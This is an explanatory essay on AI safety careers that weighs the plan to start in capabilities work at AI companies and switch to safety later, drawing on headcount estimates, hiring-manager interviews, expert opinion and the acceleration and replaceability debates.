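# Career advice for entering AI safety, and the plan to start in capabilities work and switch later

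## What are capabilities work and safety work, and why do people start in one hoping to reach the other?

AI safety is the field that tries to reduce the risk of catastrophe from artificial intelligence, whether from a system that pursues aims its makers never intended or from a person who misuses one. The field is small and hard to enter, while the industry that builds AI systems is far larger, hires quickly and pays well. So people drawn to AI, whether worried about the risk or just curious, often ask whether they should take an industry job first and move to safety once they have something to offer. Supporters of this plan think the job teaches skills that safety organisations have no time to teach. Critics think the work helps bring dangerous systems closer, and that many who mean to switch never will. Neither side has much data, and much of the debate rests on argument and the personal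 experience of people in the field.

### The terms

Capabilities work is research, engineering or business work whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful or more widely built. It includes getting ten thousand chips to train one model without wasting time, and signing up banks as customers, since the revenue helps pay for the next model. Safety work is technical, policy or security work whose main aim is to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI. It includes testing whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and drafting government rules for reporting dangerous incidents.

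Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. They employ people in both capabilities and safety work. A research engineer at Google DeepMind might do capabilities work, such as making a model better at mathematics, or safety work, such as looking for signs that it deceives its users.

Career capital means the skills, contacts, credentials, savings and character that make later work more effective. A machine-learning engineer two years into a first job has some of it, such as practice with a large codebase, colleagues who would vouch for the engineer's work, and money in the bank. Value drift is a change in a person's aims or beliefs that the person would not have endorsed beforehand. It has happened to the engineer if they took the job out of worry about AI and now find the worry overblown, mainly because their colleagues do. A change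 of position after studying the evidence may be learning instead, but the two can look alike from the outside.

Under the plan to switch later, a person takes a capabilities job now, intending to move to safety work afterwards, and counts on building career capital faster than value drift sets in.

### Why the line blurs

Under these definitions, a job counts as capabilities work because of its main effect and as safety work because of its main aim, so the same job can be both. Work on reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known example.

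A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. After this training, it is good at continuing a passage but rather bad at doing what a user asks. To correct this, a company pays people to compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then have the language model produce many answers and adjust it to favour the kind that the reward model scores highly.

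Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, showed in 2017 that a system could use human feedback to learn a goal that nobody knew how to write as a formula. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3. Raters preferred answers from a retrained version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original, which had 175 billion. The retrained models also invented fewer facts. Later that year OpenAI used much the same method to make ChatGPT. Safety researchers had wanted the technique because it made models better behaved, but it also made them far easier to sell.

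Learning from human feedback is still hard to classify as safety or capabilities work. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists ways of doing it at larger scale among the promising approaches to safety in its guide *AI safety technical research*, but also warns that some people in the field think others' strategies increase the risk. Academics who study how to fool a neural network, or how to hide a trigger inside one, may also do useful safety work without calling it that.

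Job titles are therefore an unreliable guide to whether a job is safety work or capabilities work. An engineer who builds the software that raters use to compare answers helps make the model both better behaved and easier to sell. Employers' descriptions of themselves are even less reliable. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* objects that the 80,000 Hours job board introduced Anthropic to applicants as "an AI safety and research company", with no warning about conduct that the post considers risky. Whether or not the complaint is fair, applicants still need to find out what the particular team does.

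### Five groups of jobs

The jobs below fall into rough groups, which differ in what people learn in them and in how much harm the work might do. Several of the job titles come from FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), a page on a site that tracks job adverts, which counted 749 open posts at OpenAI on 21 August 2026.

| Group | What people in it do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and scaling | Gather data, design the model and run the long first stage of training on very many chips | Software Engineer, Data Acquisition; Software Engineer, Collective Communication |
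| Post-training and products | Turn the raw model into an assistant or agent, and build the software around it | Research Engineer, Retrieval & Search |
| Business roles | Sell access, strike partnerships, raise money, recruit | A manager who sells an AI model to hospitals |
| Safety teams inside companies | Study how models go wrong, test them for dangerous abilities, build safeguards | Researcher, Alignment; Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training |
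| Safety work outside companies | Evaluate models independently, do research at universities and nonprofits, advise or staff governments | An evaluator at the nonprofit METR; an official at the UK's AI Security Institute |

The first three groups are normally capabilities work and the last two safety work. Most of the hard cases are in post-training, where the same people may teach a model both to refuse dangerous requests and to write better spreadsheets. Security is also hard to classify. Protecting a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model) from theft reduces the risk of catastrophe fairly directly, while securing a shopping feature mostly protects the business.

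### How many people do each

Nobody keeps a register of safety workers. The most detailed public count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), estimates that there were about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 400. The author searched for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety.

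That method both overcounts and undercounts. Apart Research, a nonprofit, appears twice in the technical list, once with 10 people and once with 40. An employee of a Cambridge research centre listed with 25 people replied that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. An academic who works on technical safety objected that the count misses everyone who does such work outside organisations labelled as AI safety, and expected these omissions to outweigh the overcounting. The author accepted that the figure actually measures staff at AI safety organisations.

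The entries for frontier AI companies look especially low, with 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Six months later, the newspaper columnist Olson (2026) reported higher numbers in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. The companies had declined to say how many safety staff they employed, so Olson asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news reports. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the version of the column in Mint, reports that the search found 373 safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373.

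Glass.ai counted generously. It included fellows on temporary contracts, and its definition of safety covered protecting users' mental health as well as preventing catastrophe. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still called the estimates too low, and again supplied none of their own. Replacing the company figures in the 2025 count with Glass.ai's would raise the total to roughly 1,400. Given the growth since then and the people both methods miss, between one thousand and a few thousand seems a reasonable guess for the end of 2026.

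People doing capabilities work are harder to count because no published figure matches the definition. Subtracting Glass.ai's count of safety staff from the four companies' total headcount leaves between ten and eleven thousand people, including lawyers and accountants as well as researchers. That number is already out of date. Anthropic alone had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up from roughly 940 twenty-one months earlier, according to its share-sale filing as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026).

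CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that 519,000 people in the United States worked on AI development in March 2026, meaning that they design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI systems. CSET based the estimate on employee profiles and excluded people who merely use AI tools in another job. Most of these workers are presumably nowhere near a frontier AI company, and someone who tunes a model for an insurer does little to hasten the most powerful systems. The figure still gives job seekers a sense of the odds. By Glass.ai's estimate, frontier companies have roughly thirty jobs outside safety for every safety job, and AI development workers across the American industry outnumber the world's known safety workers by several hundred to one.

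### Why safety jobs are hard to get

AI safety is a small field, but it does not take every competent person who applies. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly on the technical side, to find out why. MATS runs one of the best-known fellowships, which are training programmes of some months that prepare people for jobs in AI safety. Teichman described the results as a synthesis of impressions.

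Their account starts with a shortage of supervisors. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the mentoring gets worse, and money does not quickly produce more senior researchers. Organisations that cannot train people therefore hire researchers who can already choose a problem, work on it alone and contribute almost at once. Because a mistaken hire would use up scarce supervision, managers rely heavily on having worked with a candidate, or on the word of a colleague whose judgement they know. Interviewees trusted this more than credentials, interviews or publications. Fellowships matter largely because they let a senior person watch a candidate work for several months. MATS has an interest in that conclusion, though its interviewees also complained that three months is often too short to tell who can work independently. A few larger organisations had the capacity to grow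 but were held back by internal limits on headcount.

Safety jobs inside frontier AI companies also fall into two kinds, according to the interviews. Researchers explore new ideas, and engineers in implementation roles build those ideas into products, where a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. Implementation roles require senior software engineering skills that people usually learn over years in industry, and the companies fill them mainly with engineers they already employ.

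AI seems to be making junior technical jobs harder to get. Interviewees found that experienced engineers get much more out of AI coding tools than juniors, who tend to accept bad code without noticing. They expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, but it may fall sooner. Rai (2026), in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports from Anthropic's filing that Claude models wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, while its engineers spent more of their time directing and reviewing. People who plan to start in capabilities work and switch later may struggle with the first step, because junior capabilities jobs may become as scarce as junior safety jobs.

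Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet a rough projection from spring 2026 had 2,000 to 2,500 people finishing such programmes that year. If that is roughly right, a single year's fellows outnumber the entire field as counted in September 2025. Long-running job adverts may also be a sign of slow hiring, though they are weaker evidence. FirstIn found that OpenAI's advert for an alignment researcher had been open for two years and its advert for robustness and safety training for more than three. But a company might hire steadily through an advert it leaves up for years, and some of OpenAI's ordinary engineering posts had been open nearly as long.

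Experience in another profession does not reliably get people past the bottleneck. In a separate set of interviews, 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 leaders and recruiters within it described the process. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years in technology, law, government, health care and elsewhere. One went through eight stages over eight months for a post managing a small team. Nine did not know which signals employers were looking for, and three organisations said they had trouble judging credentials from outside the field. Seven of the professionals could no longer justify the effort.

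Employers had difficulties too. One received 670 applications for one post. Another routinely saw at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance, and a third found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly once they tried the work. The interviews probably overstate the frustration, because most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article on the same problem, and the write-up does not separate those who had found a job from those still searching. Still, the interviews suggest that some of the shortage comes from how organisations hire, as well as from the lack of mentors.

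People who meet these obstacles tend to turn to a few advisers. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that publishes career guides, runs a job board and offers free individual advice, and it now focuses mainly on AI. Probably Good, also a nonprofit, gives career advice across a broader range of causes. Successif helps people in the middle or later part of their careers move into AI safety. Fellowships such as MATS and Astra give newcomers a mentor and a project, and in practice vet them for employers.

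If safety organisations cannot afford to train beginners, a beginner can plan to let another employer pay for the training and switch to safety later. 80,000 Hours tells readers that they may need several years to build skills, and that for many people the best test of their fit would be a job as a machine-learning engineer outside safety. It adds that exceptionally talented people have moved into safety from other quantitative fields in less than a year, so taking such a job first is not always necessary.

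The MATS interviews suggest that the reasoning holds best for engineers already at a frontier AI company, who can become known to its safety staff and apply for the implementation roles that outsiders rarely get. Safety employers said they most trust a recommendation from someone they know, which an engineer at an ordinary software firm still lacks despite gaining skill and savings.

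## What does a capabilities job teach that safety work can use?

A capabilities job can make someone a better engineer or researcher, show them how companies build the most capable models, and introduce them to people who may later recommend them. Some people who take one also hope to make their colleagues more careful. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, heavily revised in 2024), 80,000 Hours ranks frontier AI companies among the best places to gain career capital for AI safety, but it advises against most jobs there unless readers have great confidence in the company's leadership.

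The evidence for and against this training is nearly all argument and testimony. Several people have asked safety employers what they look for or counted the qualities they want, but no study seems to have followed people trained in different places to see who later did better safety work.

### Engineering and research skill

An engineer on a pretraining team learns to work in a large shared codebase, run experiments across thousands of chips, and find out why a training run has gone wrong. Safety research on large models requires much the same skills. For instance, a researcher testing whether a model hides what it knows may have to train and debug several versions of it. In Teichman's interviews for MATS, employers listed navigating a large production codebase among the skills applicants lack, and some wanted fellowships to provide practice at it.

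Capabilities work also tends to give quicker feedback. Beginners can check whether a change to the training method improves a model's scores, so they soon find out which of their ideas were bad. In much safety research, it is unclear what success would look like. When one person made this argument on an AI safety forum, someone replied that it was like looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. On this view, people who will have to do research without clear feedback should start practising as early as they can.

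Teichman's interviewees lend the objection some support. Research taste was perhaps the most important skill they described, and the hardest to teach. It is the ability to pick a promising question, keep the project manageable and set priorities without constant guidance. A junior engineer in a big company usually works on a question that somebody else chose. Employers currently favour researchers who can run experiments quickly within an existing line of work, but most of the technical organisations expected people who open up new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over the execution. Execution is the skill that a capabilities job teaches fastest, and it may therefore be the first to lose its value.

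How useful the experience is for safety work also depends on the job. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a collection of statements from 11 unnamed experts, Expert 1 thinks that what a junior engineer learns at a frontier company probably does more good than their work does harm. They make an exception for jobs such as fundraising or publicising the company's results, which help capabilities a great deal and teach little that safety work can use.

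Job adverts give a rough idea of how widely safety employers want engineers. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analyses three years of safety and security posts from the 80,000 Hours job board. About 21% called for software engineering, compared with 43% for research and 24% for policy. The share calling for software engineering was highest at AI companies (39%) and the UK's AI Security Institute (33%), and under 12% at other public institutions. These figures depend on the board's labels for each job's main skills, and they exclude jobs filled privately.

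### Knowledge of how frontier models are built

People who work on the most capable models learn about the models' weaknesses early and see the deadlines and commercial pressures under which companies release them. 80,000 Hours argues that this gives employees a much better understanding of the risks. Working at one of these companies may be the only way to learn some safety jobs. Teichman's interviewees said that nobody outside these companies can study how they build safeguards into commercial models.

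80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* mentions two well-known people who took such knowledge elsewhere. Jade Leung led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the widely read forecast *AI 2027*. Their careers are good evidence that experience inside an AI company can be useful outside it. They are weaker evidence for the plan to start in capabilities work and switch later, because the OpenAI roles described were not capabilities jobs and 80,000 Hours picked both people as successes.

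The knowledge also goes out of date. Some teams at frontier companies told Teichman that their way of working had completely changed in three years, so an engineer who leaves in 2030 may find that much of what they learned in 2026 is obsolete. They may not be free to share the rest. Employment contracts normally protect trade secrets, and until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

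### Contacts and credentials

A well-known employer on a CV shows that someone passed a hard selection process. Colleagues can also become references, though safety employers mainly trust people whose judgement they already know. Teichman found that these employers put little weight on ordinary academic recommendations, since every professor praises their students. Praise from a manager in pretraining may not count for much more. An engineer who manages to do a project with the company's safety team gets a better reference, and Expert 1 advises applicants to ask whether such projects are possible before accepting a purely capabilities role.

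Some employers may even count a capabilities job against an applicant. Governments and independent evaluators need to be impartial, and 80,000 Hours warns that they may worry about someone's history at a frontier company, especially if the person still owns shares in it. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that hiring managers want people who can lead work independently and who care deeply about AI risk. Three years of capabilities work may show that an applicant can lead work independently, but the applicant will have to show concern about AI risk in some other way.

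Publishing is one way for engineers to show their skills. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), a survey of 38 people who run safety organisations, respondents strongly recommended publishing projects, blog posts and tools, because employers can judge these directly. An engineer whose best work is secret would have to do extra work in the evenings to have something to publish.

### Influence on colleagues

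An employee who worries about catastrophe might persuade others to take more care. Expert 10 calls employees part of an organisation's conscience, and advises them to spend at least 95% of their working time doing the job well, because criticism carries more weight from a high performer. Criticism sometimes works. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI staff who raised concerns about the company's political activities obtained clarifications and commitments. But a beginner has little standing to do this. Expert 4, who cautiously favours capabilities jobs as training, would take one to lobby for safety only if it were very senior. 80,000 Hours regards influence as a bonus and doesn't think it should be a main reason to join.

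Expert 8 makes a much broader case for spreading people worried about AI across machine learning. Safety researchers once considered it marginal to study the inner workings of neural networks or to align existing models, and many now think both are valuable. Expert 8 expects the same to happen with subjects that look like capabilities work today, such as robustness, continual learning and how people work with AI systems. Since nobody can say which of these will matter most, Expert 8 argues that people worried about AI should train in many of them and bring what they learn back to safety.

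Expert 8 also believes that safety researchers do more good by shaping their colleagues' norms than through their research. Engineers outside safety will eventually have to put safety ideas into practice, so it helps if some prominent ones already understand the problem. Expert 8 thinks one more person entering the field does little harm, because about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, and one more would increase their number by a six-thousandth. The expert adds that bringing powerful AI slightly closer today reduces safety only a little, and that this reasoning doesn't excuse large companies or funders.

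The statement includes no evidence that concerned people become prominent or change norms. It also doesn't fit well with the plan to switch later, because influence goes mainly to people who stay in a field long enough to lead it, and the plan requires them to leave. 80,000 Hours thinks the argument has some merit but is wary of it because similar reasoning can justify unethical acts. It recommends trying hard to build career capital elsewhere.

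In an email that a correspondent published with permission in 2018, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch predicted that people who enter capabilities research because they care about safety will feel pressure to pretend, to themselves or to others, that their work is relevant to it. Critch worried that companies would then have whole departments of people who seem to care about safety but do little to improve it, making everyone feel safer than they should. Critch had seen the same thing among environmentalists who study the roots of an obscure tree and say they are working on climate change, but can only describe a long chain of possibilities when asked how their work helps. Critch much preferred the approach of other climate scientists, who had roughly estimated their own chance of soon finding a bacterium that could safely remove carbon dioxide from the air.

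Critch tells advisers to stop encouraging people in general to go into AI so that they will be around to make it safe. Working near a dangerous technology does not make it less dangerous. But Critch doesn't want to discourage worried individuals from capabilities research, as long as they keep career growth and safety separate. They should first study whatever helps them understand safety, preferably in a good graduate programme, without claiming that the results help anyone else. Once they know enough to contribute, they should start choosing projects for their effect on the world. For example, a student who spends a year making image classifiers train faster can honestly say that it taught them how training works, but shouldn't call it a safety project.

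A reader of the email objected that students who mostly absorb knowledge never learn whether they can produce any, and described excellent students who were lost once they had to find a new problem. Critch accepts that people can learn by producing things, so the disagreement may be small. Another reader doubted that anyone can separate capabilities work from safety work so cleanly. Teaching models to learn from fewer examples is ordinary capabilities research, but it might also let them learn human values from the amount of data people could realistically supply. That may be true, but it is also the kind of justification Critch expects people to give themselves.

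### Do the people who get these jobs need the training?

One critic of frontier companies advises every software engineer who asks to stay away from them. The critic used to accept the argument that working at one builds useful career capital, but changed their mind after learning how hard it is to get hired. The critic now argues that anyone a frontier company would hire for machine-learning research can probably already do good safety research elsewhere. The critic also says these companies are poor places to learn, with confused hierarchies, high turnover and little mentoring.

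Employers' statements only partly support this. BlueDot's hiring managers accepted a few impressive projects in place of years of experience, and someone who can pass a frontier company's research interviews can presumably produce those. Several of the 38 leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey said that talent or one to three years of relevant experience, plus a short course or fellowship, can be enough to get hired. But they excluded technical research posts, the ones the critic has in mind. For those posts, employers want research taste and a reference they trust, and an offer from a pretraining team doesn't prove that a candidate has either.

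Being able to do safety research also doesn't guarantee a paid job doing it. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026), a small count of 69 open roles at eight safety organisations in June 2026, classed 6% as open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. The critic is probably right about an established researcher with several job offers. But a promising graduate may have an offer from a frontier company and none from a safety organisation, and would still have to find funding for safety research.

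The critic's claim doesn't cover non-research roles, for which a capabilities job may teach the wrong things. The 38 leaders struggled most to find people who could be great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understand AI. None of these people would gain much from two years of tuning models. Management is an exception. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) calls research management a substantial bottleneck, because it requires both management experience and some familiarity with safety research. In Zurek's data, 52% of leadership posts listed management skills and only 3% listed software engineering. An engineer who has run a team of eight may therefore have more to offer than one who has spent the same years becoming a better programmer.

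### The Agrippa exchange

In 2022 a user called Agrippa started an argument about capabilities work on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. At the movement's events, Agrippa kept meeting capabilities researchers and people who sold AI products, and couldn't understand why they were there. Most people at the events seemed to agree that such work was about the worst thing anyone could legally do, yet they treated it as a normal job. Agrippa thought they would shun a lobbyist for the nuclear arms industry and should consider shunning people who worked on AI capabilities too. Agrippa also partly blamed 80,000 Hours for advertising ordinary jobs at OpenAI.

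Several people defended capabilities jobs. One wrote that for many people capabilities work is the best way to gain skills before moving to safety, and that a career split evenly between the two would probably be much better than not working on AI at all. Agrippa replied that it would be nice to know how many people follow this plan and how many of them switch to safety, and suspected that most never do. Another defender credited safety-minded employees with setting up the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and feared that less careful people would replace them if they left. Agrippa found it hard to imagine what a well-meaning physicist on the Manhattan Project could have done to reduce the danger of nuclear war. Others expected that shunning the AI industry would backfire because the safety community was much smaller.

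The fullest defence of capabilities jobs as training came from Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who, according to the podcast Manifold, worked on OpenAI's governance team before resigning. Ngo thought capabilities work might be among the most harmful things a person could do directly, though he was quite unsure of this. He also thought it was among the most valuable ways to build skills, so people should stay charitable towards those who did it, at least until they could learn about as well by doing safety work and get into it about as easily. Agrippa replied that there was a middle course between charity and shunning. Members of Agrippa's cryptocurrency investment group had promised in advance to give away everything they earned above $2 million after tax, and Agrippa suggested that people who take capabilities jobs for the sake of safety could make similarly firm commitments before anyone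 credited them with good intentions.

When someone asked Ngo for his thoughts about four years later, he replied that Agrippa had been "significantly closer to the correct position than I was". He added that both of them should have asked what they meant by alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) and capabilities research, because if the two are so similar, it is hard to see how one could be extremely good and the other extremely bad. He had begun to think this through in 2024, apparently in *Defining alignment research*, which argues that alignment and capabilities are primarily properties of AI systems and that it is a mistake to sort research into the two kinds. In another recent comment, he worried that effective altruism would mainly end up as a recruiting pipeline for Anthropic.

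His change of mind deserves some weight because he is informed and once defended the position he gave up, but his reply is brief testimony with no new facts about careers. He doubts that some of what people call safety work does much good, though he didn't say that capabilities jobs teach nothing useful. If he is right, skills that prepare someone for that work are worth less than he had assumed, wherever they learned them.

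### Other places to learn the same skills

The condition Ngo set in 2022 is a useful test today. Direct routes into safety work have grown much since then, and the best fellowships provide mentors and probably teach safety research better than a capabilities job does. In the 80,000 Hours survey, leaders recommended BlueDot's courses most often, followed by the Talos Fellowship, which is for policy, and then MATS. But places are still scarce, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. So Ngo's condition looks close to met in how well the direct routes teach, but not in how easy they are to get into.

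Academic groups offer more time. A doctoral student has several years to choose questions, fail at some and publish the results, which is good practice for research taste. In most technical fields, the university also pays them a salary. Expert 6 tells students to pick whatever projects will teach them most and not to worry about whether they advance capabilities, because very few student projects matter in the end. The main drawbacks are the time a doctorate takes and less access to the largest models. Someone who expects the decisive period for AI within three years may not want to spend five years on a doctorate.

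Working at an ordinary software firm teaches people to write reliable code and work in a large shared codebase, and does little to speed up development of the most powerful AI. Leaders in the survey recommended startups in particular, for engineering and operations experience and for learning to move fast. Engineers in these jobs rarely meet safety researchers, so they have to seek them out separately. One suggestion from a forum discussion is to work three or four days a week and spend the rest on safety projects, which would also give the engineer something to publish.

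Work at a company that builds AI products away from the frontier, such as tools that help doctors read scans, is closer to safety research. Engineers there learn to adapt models, measure their mistakes and find out why they fail on unusual cases. 80,000 Hours recommends such companies as places to learn machine learning without advancing the most powerful systems, though a firm that pays to use OpenAI's models adds to OpenAI's revenue.

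Together these places can teach most of what safety employers ask for. A capabilities job at a frontier company is clearly better mainly for people who want to build safeguards into that company's own models, because outsiders rarely get those jobs.

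## How much harm does one person in a capabilities job do?

People can learn most of what safety employers want outside the frontier AI companies, so the case for a capabilities job also depends on how much harm the job does. Nobody has measured how much one more employee at such a company speeds up the arrival of powerful AI. The available estimates rest on argument, informed opinion, and some testimony about what particular researchers' work led to. They suggest that most junior employees make very little difference and that a few senior ones make a large difference. People who agree on that still disagree about whether it is acceptable to add a little to a very large danger.

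### The acceleration argument

Acceleration means bringing very powerful AI closer in time, which leaves less time to make it safe. In its guide to frontier companies, 80,000 Hours gives this as the main reason to stay away from them. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. An employee improves the company's models, or brings in money that pays for better ones.
2. The company therefore builds very powerful AI sooner than it would have without that employee.
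3. The world as a whole gets such AI sooner too.
4. Researchers and governments have less time to prepare.
5. A catastrophe becomes more likely.

People dispute whether one hire speeds up a company, and whether a faster company speeds up AI development overall. The company may not move any faster if someone just as good would have taken the job, or if it has plenty of engineers and too few chips. 80,000 Hours points out that one company's progress can spur its rivals to race harder, and can reach them through leaks and papers. But companies also compete for the same chips, staff and investors, so a gain for one may slow another.

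The best-known objection to the fourth step is the overhang argument, which holds that steady progress now is safer than a sudden jump later. Chip factories keep growing whether or not AI researchers make progress. If research stalled for five years and then resumed, companies could run a new method on a huge stock of chips at once, and capabilities would jump. Safety researchers would then have little time with models that resemble the dangerous ones but are still safe to study.

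In *What just happened?* (2026), Ngo objects that people used this argument to defend speeding up whichever part of AI they worked on, and assumed that something else would hold progress back. He remembers OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce the overhang in chips. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories. 80,000 Hours thinks that those plans cast doubt on Altman's sincerity but don't refute the general argument. That seems right, but many safety researchers now take seriously the idea that AI systems could soon improve their own software very quickly without more chips. If that happens, using up the overhang in chips will give little protection.

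Some safety work also becomes easier once more capable models exist, which offsets part of the time lost when they arrive sooner. Expert 3 in the 80,000 Hours survey responds with an example. Suppose a safety problem takes 20 years to solve without artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) and 10 years with it, and humanity has only five years between inventing AGI and someone destroying the world with it. Researchers can solve half the problem in those five years, but they must solve the other half beforehand, which takes ten years at the slower rate. If capabilities work brings AGI sooner than that, they can't make up the lost time afterward.

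On the last step, Expert 4 says that if AGI arrives sooner, fewer groups may be able to build it, which could make the critical period easier to manage. But safety-minded employees would also have less time to reach influential positions. An unusually careful company staying ahead of careless ones might also help. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith gives this as part of his reason for joining Anthropic. He thinks the company probably does more good than harm, but is less sure of this than he would like. He also thinks the technology it builds has at least a one in ten chance of destroying humanity's future.

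80,000 Hours settles on the rule of thumb that, until someone knows how to build transformative AI safely, people shouldn't do work if one of its main effects is to bring such AI closer. It calls the rule "pretty reasonable" but allows exceptions where the work probably reduces risk by more than it adds.

### What the 11 experts said

80,000 Hours asked 22 people for their views on roles that advance capabilities. It chose the people it thought would be best informed, knowing they held a range of views. Eleven sent a summary of their opinion, which it published anonymously with light edits. It thinks these answers probably represent the range of views in the wider group. However, because it chose whom to ask and half didn't answer, the number of people on each side means little. The answers are also old. Expert 11 writes about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, as a future model.

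Three of the 11 experts oppose capabilities work. Expert 7 allows some of it for a large benefit but tells people to be sceptical by default. Experts 2 and 6 think whether it is acceptable depends on the type of work, and Expert 2 adds that some parts of safety are so closely tied to capabilities that a complete solution has to include them. The other five would accept a capabilities job under certain conditions.

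Expert 3 believes that hastening AGI is by far the largest effect of capabilities work, and that insight into the field or influence over colleagues can't make up for it. Expert 3 adds that taking such a job weakens the message conscientious people would send by refusing. Expert 5 says nobody has a plan for AGI that doesn't destroy the world, and finds it unacceptable to publish advances or make AI companies look like good investments. Expert 9 argues that a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities both gives safety research more time and contributes to it, and calls it extremely irresponsible to speed up AI so that a friendlier company gets there first.

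On the other side, Expert 10 agrees that speeding up capabilities is bad, all else equal, but thinks effective altruists worry about it too much, because one engineer's effect is usually small and the skills, contacts and influence they gain can easily outweigh it. Expert 11 cares most about whether the leading companies can trust each other enough to agree on rules. In this expert's view, honestly persuading one company that a rival is even 1% less likely to betray it is enough to justify a capabilities job there, but people who can't judge whether they are building such trust should probably avoid capabilities research. It's hard to see how a new engineer could meet that condition.

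Expert 6 finds the label "capabilities" nearly useless for judging a project and instead asks whether the work removes an obstacle to AGI. The main example of such work is making it cheaper to train large models that understand the world. Expert 6 would avoid it, even for the sake of learning, unless it clearly helps safety or the people doing it take careful precautions. Expert 6 is fairly relaxed about capabilities work in general, but this advice rules out many of the pretraining jobs that best teach large-scale training.

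Much of the disagreement is about how scarce time is, which neither Expert 3 nor Expert 8 measures. Expert 3 thinks humanity is using up time it badly needs, while Expert 8, who favours spreading people worried about AI across machine learning, thinks losing a little time now would reduce safety only slightly.

### Which jobs do the most harm

In 2024, 80,000 Hours judged that training larger models on more data with more chips did the most to bring transformative AI closer, and that better algorithms and data might matter a lot too. It thought that work after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and building applications, mattered less directly, though good products attract investment that pays for the next model. That ranking now looks doubtful because companies have since learned to produce much of a model's reasoning ability through reinforcement learning after pretraining. Some post-training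 engineers may therefore improve the next model as much as their colleagues in pretraining do.

Products can matter more than they seem to at the time. Ngo counts the launch of ChatGPT among the events that did most to speed up AI, because it drew many billions of dollars into the field. An engineer who made ChatGPT pleasant to talk to may have sped up AI more than many people who worked on training efficiency.

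Business staff contribute to capabilities indirectly, because their success pays for the people who improve the models. Carlsmith suggests that, as a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing. A recruiter who fills ten research posts clearly does this. Work away from the frontier raises much less concern. Expert 6 doesn't think most academic machine learning removes obstacles to AGI, and Expert 11 considers basic work at a small company fine if it doesn't advance the state of the art.

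Seniority probably matters more than the type of job. In 2019, according to a history that Ngo quotes, DeepMind's leaders doubted that language models could lead to AGI, since the models had no contact with the physical world. Then Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI, knowing that it had built much larger models than it had released. He warned his colleagues that they were falling behind, and in 2020 he helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Others would surely have persuaded DeepMind eventually, but Irving seems to have brought the decision forward, and a junior engineer can't change a company's direction that way.

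Publishing results spreads the effect to other companies. Expert 5 finds AI jobs acceptable at companies that neither push the frontier nor publish. Expert 3 would tolerate some capabilities research if a safety-focused team kept it strictly private, but warns that most teams promising secrecy will publish enough clues for others to follow. Expert 11 notes that an employee with an idea that would bring AGI six months closer could keep it from their employer.

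Keeping quiet can hurt a research group, however. Jan Kulveit, of the ACS research group in Prague, replied to Ngo that in early 2023 the group saw how much language models would gain from space to write out their thoughts. The group considered this an obvious way to advance capabilities, so it didn't publish the idea and worked on theory instead. It got almost no credit for that, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Its silence probably did little to delay progress, because other researchers soon had the same ideas. For the same reason, a junior employee who publishes a modest result probably does little extra harm.

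### Would someone else do the work anyway?

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work if you had not. Whether turning down an offer from a frontier company would change anything depends on how the company hires. Applicants often conclude that it would change nothing, because these companies receive far more applications than they have jobs.

Suppose a company has one opening on its pretraining team and offers it to Ana. Ben, the runner-up, would do the job 90% as well. If Ana declines, the company hires Ben and loses a tenth of what Ana would have done. But Ben may already have an offer from another AI firm, which would then have to replace him. Once every firm in the chain has found a replacement, the industry has lost Ana and gained someone who was just below its hiring bar, and the difference between those two may be much more than a tenth of Ana's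 work.

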